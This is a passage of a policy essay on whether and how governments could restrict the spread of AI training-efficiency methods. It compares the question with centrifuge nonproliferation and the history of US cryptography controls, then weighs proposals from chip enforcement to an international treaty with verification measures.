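In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that because of centrifuges, controlling technology is no longer enough to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nearly every state could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or restricted materials, and the plant would be very hard to find. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what a centrifuge requires. He therefore wants governments to focus on making states less likely to want a bomb, by reducing threats to their security and making nuclear weapons a source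 of shame instead of status.

Kemp's main evidence is that 13 of the 20 states he studied built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. This contradicts an older view that countries seeking a bomb usually depend on other states, companies or smugglers. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the weapons analyst David Albright put forward that view at an event hosted by Carnegie (2010).

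The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider which countries wanted a bomb. Italy and Sweden could develop their own centrifuges but never built weapons. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, whose programmes caused the most alarm, all used technology taken from Urenco. Controls on technology may therefore have mattered most for the countries that most wanted to evade them, even though many others could have developed centrifuges without help.

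Acton also thinks the barriers are higher than Kemp suggests. He estimates that developing enrichment on a useful scale would cost a few hundred million dollars or more, even for a state with stolen designs. Kemp's figure of $20 million is for a single small plant, built by a country that has already learned how. Kemp accepts that running a research programme is hard, and that poor organisation held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who largely agrees with Kemp, notes that controls still force states to spend time solving problems themselves and make it harder to build high-performance machines.

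Another reply is that the wider system has worked much better than people once expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. But this record also supports Kemp, because many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Acton gives inspectors some of the credit. They cannot physically stop a state, but they can expose it early, and they found enough evidence to report violations by Iran, North Korea and Syria. He thinks small hidden centrifuge plants are almost certainly still their hardest technical problem.

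### Where the comparison with AI holds

In both uranium enrichment and AI training, a published method can outlast attempts to control it. Zippe's report was already circulating by the time governments agreed on secrecy. Secrecy could still protect later, better centrifuges, which helped Urenco keep a commercial lead, but the old design is enough to enrich uranium for a first bomb. Secrecy therefore did more for the relative goal of staying ahead than for the absolute goal of denying others a capability. A government that started classifying AI training methods now would be in the same position, because anyone with enough chips could still build whatever today's published methods make possible.

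The nuclear case also shows that export controls can keep working for decades after much of the science is public, but their success depended on conditions that AI chips mostly do not meet.

### A minimum for bombs but not for models

The most important of these is that a bomb needs a minimum mass of fissile material. Experienced designers can reduce that mass only so far, and the IAEA can plan its inspections around figures of 25 and 8 kilograms. There must also be a minimum amount of training compute for a given capability, but nobody has worked out what it is or shown that current methods are close to it.

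In the earlier example, sixteen chips were enough only after the compute needed had fallen 500-fold. If the uranium-235 needed for a bomb fell 500-fold, 50 grams would be enough, and a state could hide the theft of that amount within the measurement errors of a large plant. Nuclear inspections would also fail against Toner's imagined bomb, which keeps needing less uranium.

Fissile material is also easier to track after the fact than computation. Uranium-235 that enters a plant has to be somewhere afterwards, so an inspector who arrives months later can still notice that some is missing. An inspector can count chips too, but can't tell from the count what they calculated last month. The same chips can also train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

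Nuclear technology and AI chips both have important civilian uses. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium have few peaceful uses, but enrichment plants also make reactor fuel, and a plant that can fuel a single large reactor could instead make material for dozens of bombs a year. The bigger difference is how much there is to inspect. Acton counted only 14 states with enrichment plants in 2016, and governments own or license nearly every nuclear facility. Companies use AI chips for ordinary business in data centres worldwide, and inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from millions of legitimate jobs.

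Leaked information is also more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons. Pakistan needed years of factory work to use Khan's blueprints, and a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Code for a new training method can also run immediately, although making it work across thousands of chips still takes skilled engineers.

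Kemp's alternative, working on motives, does not transfer easily to AI either. Many governments decided that a bomb would bring them more trouble than security. Few governments or companies are likely to decide the same about a better AI model, which they can sell or use every day.

Agreement on secrecy would also be harder to reach for AI. In 1960 the United States had to persuade three friendly governments, which ran the other main centrifuge programmes in the West. Today the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of the most useful AI efficiency methods, so a similar agreement would need China's consent.

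## Government limits on publishing cryptography, from the 1970s to December 2026

The United States has tried to control cryptographic algorithms even though they spread as easily as AI training methods. From the late 1970s until 2000, it mainly tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, which keeps messages secret. In late 2026, it turned to controlling methods for breaking encryption, which AI models had begun to find.

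### Warnings and secrecy orders, 1977–78

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's communications. Until the 1970s it had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. Academics ended that near-monopoly by inventing public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which still protects much of the internet.

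In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an engineer at the NSA, warned the IEEE, a professional society, that its cryptography conferences might break the law. American arms export rules covered technical data about cipher machines, and he argued that presenting such data to foreigners could count as an export. A Senate committee later accepted that Meyer had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper until its lawyers approved. At a symposium that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford gave his students' talks for them, because the university was less sure it could defend students in court than a professor.

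In April 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications under a 1951 law. One was for a cipher device from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other was for a cheap voice scrambler from Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor. Either man could have gone to prison for two years for discussing his own invention. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that autumn.

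Meyer's legal theory did not last long either. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The opinion did not change the export rules, but it would have made it hard for the government to prosecute an academic.

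### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still thought that open research could help foreign governments protect their messages or attack American ones. He wanted legal controls but agreed to discuss the problem with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group, which proposed in February 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication.

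An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at about the same time. If the agency objected, it would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed, and suggest changes. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only give advice, so the author would remain free to publish.

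Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research. But the NSA asked for changes to very few papers, and researchers gradually stopped submitting their work. The scheme gave the agency an early look at some papers and let both sides avoid a fight over legislation. It did little to stop cryptographic knowledge from spreading, since foreign researchers had no reason to take part and American ones could ignore the agency's requests.

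In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Export limits and the Bernstein case

By the 1990s, the dispute was mainly about software. The government treated encryption programs as munitions, and from 1992 it readily allowed companies to export mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Someone without the key can try every possibility, and each extra bit doubles the number, so a 40-bit key has

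2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible values

An agency with large computers could search through all the possible 40-bit keys, while most other people could not. But like a fixed compute threshold, the 40-bit limit meant less as computers improved. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

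The government also tried to keep access to messages through hardware. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held spare keys. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts that companies and security researchers opposed the chip, and that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in its design. The administration eventually dropped the proposal.

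Under the export rules, the State Department let people export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its code as a book, shipped the book abroad and scanned it back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged this distinction. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, since programmers use it to express ideas. The judge then ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it set no firm deadlines for decisions and gave applicants no proper way to have a court review them.

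In May 1999 a panel of appeal judges upheld the trial judge's ruling in the Bernstein case by two to one. The full court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of almost any strength to most private customers after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code publicly after telling the government where to find it. The case ended in 2003 without a binding appeal ruling, although another appeals court had found in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

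The courts were only one reason the government retreated. A 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the limits cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption. The controls had probably delayed its widespread use by several years, which was valuable to the NSA. But they also left weak "export" settings in internet software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use those settings.

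### What the companies and the government have confirmed

For most of 2026, AI companies published their work on breaking encryption (cryptanalysis). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

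On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic first showed them to outside cryptographers and the US government. This resembled the 1981 review, except that Anthropic also consulted independent experts. The results again had no practical effect on current systems, though Anthropic became less confident in the standards' long-term security.

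The next announcement, made by the NSA and two other agencies on 2 December, gave no technical details. It said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, in an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

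Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were also making it harder for their models to help develop new attacks, and planned to finish switching their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

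Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. The engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method with shorter keys than RSA, is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considers reliable. The two accounts agree, but Valsorda's is an inference and Schneier's is second-hand.

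### What unnamed sources told reporters

The joint statement did not mention any pause in research, and the news reports of one rely mostly on unnamed sources. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its two sources said that Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

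The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking findings.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Axios reported the same day that private talks had begun in the summer (reposted by interstice, 2026, as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work, but Axios could not tell whether every company had paused.

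OpenAI CEO Sam Altman came close to confirming part of this when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine how companies do such work and who sees the results. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions.

Some later coverage made the proposals sound more settled than Reuters had. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) described an NSA directive that would cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research. Reuters had reported only that the agency was considering restrictions. It could not establish whether they would become formal rules or how widely they would apply.

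### Legal authority

Reuters also could not determine how the government would impose such rules or which agency would enforce them. The NSA sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive networks, but it has no general power to regulate private research.

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a private discovery would not be classified automatically. Nuclear technology is an exception, because some information about it is secret from the moment it is created. A company could agree to secrecy in a contract, but an independent mathematician who found the same weakness would not be bound by one. The 1951 law behind Davida's secrecy order applies only to inventions in patent applications.

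Export controls are a more plausible tool. The Commerce Department, which used them in June against two of Anthropic's models, could try to require a licence before a company shares an unpublished code-breaking method with foreign employees. Stopping an American from publishing one would be much harder. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion and the Bernstein rulings suggest that a court might reject a general licensing system, but neither binds courts today. Judges might still accept a narrow, temporary order against publishing a working attack on banks, because it is far more dangerous than a student's encryption program.

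For now, the companies are cooperating, so a court case has been unnecessary. In 1981 the NSA needed to persuade many independent academics, but in 2026 it could slow much of the most advanced American work by asking three companies. They have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so they may find a request hard to refuse even if it has no legal force.

### Objections from researchers

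Critics argue that foreign laboratories will do the work that Americans cannot. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Many of the companies' cryptographers are foreigners, and some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

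Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions would leave the public and the government more exposed, because researchers would find fewer weaknesses before attackers did. He also points to the NSA's record. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks showed that the agency had secretly tried to weaken encryption, including by influencing an official standard, which damaged trust in the government's role.

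Soghoian makes a related complaint about the secrecy of the findings. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them and could lose access to further information if they did. Everyone else has had to plan an expensive change based on hints on social media. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he has no evidence that it did.

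Another argument concerns timing. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that AI could hardly have become good at cryptanalysis at a better time, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Finding flaws in the new algorithms now would be much cheaper than finding them after billions of devices had adopted them. A pause that also covers research on the new standards would waste some of this opportunity.

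These objections are stronger against a long or broad restriction than against withholding a specific attack for a few months, as the companies chose to do. Even if China eventually finds the same weakness, each month of delay gives banks and hospitals more time to replace the affected algorithms.

### When a delay is long enough

Users can repair a cryptographic weakness by switching to a different algorithm. Once they have all switched, a delay in publishing the attack can end, because publication would do little harm to new messages.

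Whether secrecy lasts long enough depends on how quickly others rediscover the weakness. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for planning around quantum computers, which also works here. Suppose that switching takes y years and that attackers will find the weakness in r years. New messages are safe if r > y. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them later, so if some of those sent before the switch must stay secret for another x years, safety requires

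r > x + y

A company that needs six months to switch encryption will finish in time if attackers need a year. A hospital that needs two years to switch, and must keep patient records private for ten more, needs the weakness to stay secret for 12 years. Switching can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

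Switching is also slow. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems. In its advisory, the NSA told operators to plan separately for equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The warning itself may also shorten r, because attackers learn from it that a weakness exists. Valsorda's inference shows that they can also learn where to look from guidance on what to replace.

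History gives no reliable estimate of r. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT researchers. IBM's engineers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack, in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish it until 1990. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within what they described as "recent months". If their models found the same flaw, a third company with a comparable model might find it just as quickly.

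Efficiency gains in AI are similar in this respect, since a few companies often find a method first and others work it out later, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. But users cannot make a more efficient training method harmless by replacing something. In ten years, it will still reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. In this way, it is more like the encryption programs of the 1990s, which could not be recalled once people had copies, than the weaknesses of 2026.

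A short delay achieves little in the sixteen-chip example, where the owner can train the dangerous model after 5.7 years at the 3-fold rate. Holding back one method for a year would not change that date if other research continued at the same pace, because the method would be public long before the owner needed it. Holding back every new method for a year would postpone the date by only a year.

Secrecy also harms defenders less in AI than in cryptography. Hiding a weakness in encryption leaves people relying on an algorithm they should replace, so cryptographers have long insisted on publishing attacks. If a company keeps a cheaper training method secret, other researchers lose a useful tool, but no one's bank account becomes less secure.

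## Proposals for handling the disclosure of efficiency gains

The proposals range from stricter chip controls, which leave researchers free to publish, to a treaty that would ban much of the research. How much restriction makes sense depends first on whether publishing a discovery makes harm more or less likely.

### When publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent misuse.

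Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have learned its findings anyway, or if they lack the skill or equipment to use them. Those who gain most can apply the discovery but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe these attackers as being in a "Goldilocks zone".

A paper helps defenders if it alerts them to a problem they can easily fix. Software flaws are the best case, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Other problems are harder to fix. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

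Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers often borrowed their arguments for openness from software security, where publication usually helps defenders. They doubt that this holds for AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) summarises their tentative view that open publication will increasingly favour attackers as models become more capable.

Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) looks at competition between developers. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier. A leader with close rivals cannot easily stop to fix a safety problem. If making an otherwise finished system safe takes six months, a developer with a lead of less than six months has to choose between safety and staying ahead.

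Bostrom also sees benefits in openness, which makes a monopoly on advanced AI less likely and lets outsiders look for dangers. He thinks outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can measure a system's performance but can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, as long as it does not reveal too much else, but sharing algorithms is much harder to judge.

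### A method that cuts training compute 3-fold

Suppose a leading American lab finds a method that cuts training compute 3-fold at any scale. The lab can use the method whether or not it publishes, so publication mainly helps others. If the lab has ten times as many chips as a rival, keeping the method secret raises its advantage to 30-fold, and publishing it returns the advantage to 10-fold. By the earlier formula for delay, publication shortens the lab's lead from 3.1 years to 2.1 if required compute falls 3-fold a year, or from 18 months to 12 if it falls 10-fold a year.

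How much a follower gains from publication depends on how far behind it is. Suppose a lab has a third of the compute it needs for some capability, and a paper describes a method that cuts the requirement 3-fold. The lab could start training as soon as it read the paper. Without the paper, it would have to wait until it found the method itself or until other advances cut the requirement by the same amount. Those advances would take a year if requirements fell 3-fold annually, and less than six months if they fell 10-fold. Rediscovery could be faster still, since DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Publication would therefore bring the capability forward by a year at most, and perhaps by only about four months.

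The owner of sixteen chips, who needed 500 times as many before reading the paper, would still need 167 times as many afterwards. The Goldilocks zone for this discovery is therefore mostly companies, universities and governments with hundreds or thousands of chips.

Defenders can train their own models more cheaply, but unlike the users of a broken cipher, they have nothing to replace.

Safety research outside the lab would be harder if the lab kept the method secret. A university group that trains a model with 10²³ FLOP would still pay about $140,000 to rent chips, instead of $47,000. Its model would also be built differently from the ones the lab sells, so if the new method had a side effect, such as making a model's reasoning harder to follow, outsiders would have trouble discovering it.

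Regulators could get most of what they need without learning how a lab achieved an efficiency gain. To update a compute threshold, they need to know that a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. The lab could tell them this in confidence, because rivals would also learn from a public announcement that a more efficient method exists.

One such paper does limited harm, and its author can always argue that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and want researchers to ask which rule they would like the whole field to follow. The choice of rule matters here because, by the earlier rough estimate, ending publication altogether would delay the sixteen-chip owner by one to three and a half years. But Chinese companies publish some of the field's best work on efficiency, and an American researcher's restraint does not bind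 them.

### Openness with stronger chip enforcement

The least restrictive proposal is to keep publishing and enforce the chip controls better. Amodei, who argues that efficiency makes the controls more important, still favours this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has asked Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. The safety rules Amodei proposes for AI companies do not limit publication.

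Bostrom's analysis partly supports this option. If everyone has the same algorithms, compute matters more, and he thinks governments can control compute more easily than a breakthrough in a lab. A country with far more chips than its rival can therefore stay ahead while its researchers publish their findings.

Keeping the rival below a fixed level of capability is much harder. If the compute required for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a government would have to reduce the rival's usable chips by two-thirds every year to keep its capability from rising. Export controls can stop new sales, but they cannot remove the chips the rival has already installed, which remain useful for several years.

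Controlling chips while allowing publication mainly burdens chipmakers, which lose customers, and data centres, which have to check who is renting from them. Scientists lose almost nothing, and the First Amendment poses no difficulty. A government that wants only a lead in AI could reasonably adopt no further restrictions.

### Withholding by companies

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The leading American labs now reveal little about how they train their best models, mostly to protect their business. A government that wanted fewer disclosures could encourage this secrecy without a new law, because the First Amendment restricts the government and does not require companies to publish.

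Other organisations still have good reasons to publish. Bostrom notes that talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build their reputations. A company may also give away an idea that increases demand for something else it sells, as software firms do when they give away programs and charge for support. A chipmaker can likewise profit from publishing better training software. A large open literature therefore remains even when three or four labs keep their findings secret, and Chinese companies and universities contribute to it.

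Algorithmic secrets also leak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) points out that they are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. An engineer who changes jobs can remember the main idea behind a method without copying a file. Scher, who also led the drafting of the treaty discussed below, thinks that if the frontier labs neither published nor leaked anything, others would be limited to what the open-source community knew, which might be several months behind.

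A delay of several months is useful to a lab that wants time to test a model, but withholding also concentrates power. Bostrom thinks one company is more likely to make a decisive algorithmic discovery alone than to gain control of most of the world's compute. If it keeps the discovery secret, its competitors and the public may not know how far ahead it is. Openness does not fully remove this danger, since a small group could add the last missing idea to everyone else's published work.

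Companies that don't publish their methods could keep some outside scrutiny by letting independent evaluators see them. The evaluators could check a model's training and report dangers without revealing the methods. This would help the public less than open research, because a few chosen evaluators will miss things that thousands of readers might notice.

### Delayed and staged release

A lab can also publish later, or publish some parts before others. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in February 2019. It described the model but held back the parameters of the larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

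Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that researchers often wait only about a month to disclose a software flaw, while OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release for several months. But the month's wait gives a software company time to write a patch, and it was much less clear what defenders should do with the time before GPT-2's release.

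Delaying the publication of efficiency methods has the same weakness, except where inspectors are monitoring clusters above a certain size. If a new method cuts the compute needed by two-thirds, they have to start monitoring clusters a third as large, and advance notice would give them time to find those clusters. No government monitors clusters that closely today, so a delay would achieve less.

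Staged release can at least keep a method away from less skilled users for longer. Shevlane and Dafoe list what a researcher can release separately, from the basic idea to detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A lab could publish the idea behind its 3-fold method but keep the code that makes it work across thousands of chips. Strong engineering teams would soon write their own code, while weaker ones might have to wait until somebody released a working version.

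Bostrom considers a policy in which developers publish freely while dangerous AI is far off and stop when it gets close. Early publication does little harm, since most early discoveries will have spread by the time dangerous AI is close anyway. But a company that plans to stop publishing at the critical moment cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Developers would also have to recognise that moment early enough to stop.

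### Pre-publication review and the First Amendment

Under pre-publication review, an outside authority decides whether a paper would reveal too much. Scher suggests it for organisations whose work is close to what a treaty would prohibit, with automated classifiers to speed up the process. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981 is a milder precedent.

Review would slow down a field whose members often share code while they are still working on it. Reviewers would also have trouble judging papers because, as Scher admits, it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. For example, a scale-dependent innovation may save little compute in the small experiments a paper reports. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer was about translation, and a reviewer could easily have approved it without realising how useful it would become.

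Review also does not cover methods that companies never try to publish, so a lab could pass every review while using its best discoveries in secret. Foreign labs would not have to submit anything.

In the United States, compulsory review would probably face a challenge in court. The Supreme Court presumes that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, was not convinced that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper on cheaper training would be hard to stop under that test, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of work to produce a model that could be misused.

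The *Progressive* case shows that a judge may block publication of material about the hydrogen bomb, although no higher court ruled on the case. An AI company fighting a similar order would have a stronger argument because its method would also have many harmless uses.

The government has more power over people who agree to have their work reviewed before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. Officials could ask for a similar promise in return for a security clearance or access to secret data. They could also require one for research grants, though this would go against the 1985 directive that keeps most federally funded research open. These conditions would not bind a company that pays for its own research and wants nothing from the government.

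### Licensing and classification of unpublished methods

The government could leave papers alone and control methods that companies have not published. Scher and colleagues list several existing American laws that it might use, including the deemed-export rule on sharing technology with foreign employees, the 1951 law on patent secrecy and, most drastically, the born-secret rule for nuclear data.

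Extending the export rules to unpublished AI methods would be the smallest change, but it could encourage companies to publish those methods. The rules do not cover published technology, so a company could avoid applying for a licence by publishing its method. Closing that loophole would mean restricting publication, which brings back the constitutional problem. A licence requirement would also hurt labs that rely on foreign researchers, some of whom might move abroad and take their knowledge with them.

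Patent secrecy is easier to avoid, because a company that wants to keep a training method secret does not need to apply for a patent.

Classification would require an office that could decide every day which discoveries were secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration does this for the nuclear field, which is fairly narrow, but efficiency gains come from changes to data, software, model design and training settings, many of them small. One AI agent found about 20 useful changes to a single model's training code, so an office that tried to classify every such change would soon be overwhelmed. If it classified only the largest gains, researchers could still make a lot of progress with the rest.

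Secrecy would be easiest to justify for an extraordinarily powerful method that only one lab knew. Even then, the people best able to check the lab's safety claims might not have clearance, and officials would share the method with only a few companies, giving them an advantage that no competitor could legally copy.

### A treaty that restricts research

None of these options stops foreign labs from publishing. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. The two countries would form the agreement's first governing council and aim to bring in every other country.

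The earlier discussion of the treaty covered its chip rules, including the limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. The treaty would also limit training runs:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. DeepSeek used about four times that much for R1.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think the chip rules would fail without them. Required compute falls steadily, 3-fold each year, which would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. A sudden advance could be worse because it might give no warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs far less compute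 from the start.

The draft would therefore restrict methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods of training across many small sites, which could help people evade inspection. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

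An international office would classify restricted work as either "controlled", which researchers could do under monitoring, or "prohibited", which would be illegal. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The 3-fold method in the example would almost certainly be prohibited, and a researcher who found it by accident would have to report it through a secure channel.

Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A wider count would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences.

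There are partial precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1994, governments set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers would have much better-paid alternatives than those scientists did, and the restrictions might last for decades.

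Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would give up many benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. They also admit that neither the United States nor China is willing to sign such an agreement today. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A joint pause that left out other countries might last a couple of years.

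The treaty would not solve the American free-speech problem either, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Congress could more easily ban certain experiments than ban writing about them.

Critics might also fear a system that tracks researchers and decides what they may study. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but much less so for someone who expects slower progress, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the danger it was meant to prevent might never arrive.

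### How inspectors would check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 measures that could give governments confidence that others were obeying such restrictions.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, pre-publication review |
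| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, lists of approved models |
| Spread of AI models and methods | 3 | Better protection of existing algorithms and data |

Some of these measures exist in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Others, such as chips that prove which model they are running, still need a lot of development.

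Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, and automated code review to be the best way to monitor declared organisations. Pre-publication review has a smaller role, since anyone deliberately breaking the rules will not submit a paper.

Making the research illegal could have a large effect by itself, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 per cent and efficiency gains slowed in proportion, required compute would fall by about 10 per cent a year instead of 3-fold. The owner of sixteen chips would then wait 57 years instead of 5.7. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who carried on might include some of the most capable, and they could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

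### Small experiments and automated researchers

Inspectors would find small experiments very hard to detect. Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers could have developed about half of recent innovations with eight H100s. At the power use of the Amazon cluster described earlier, eight H100s would draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

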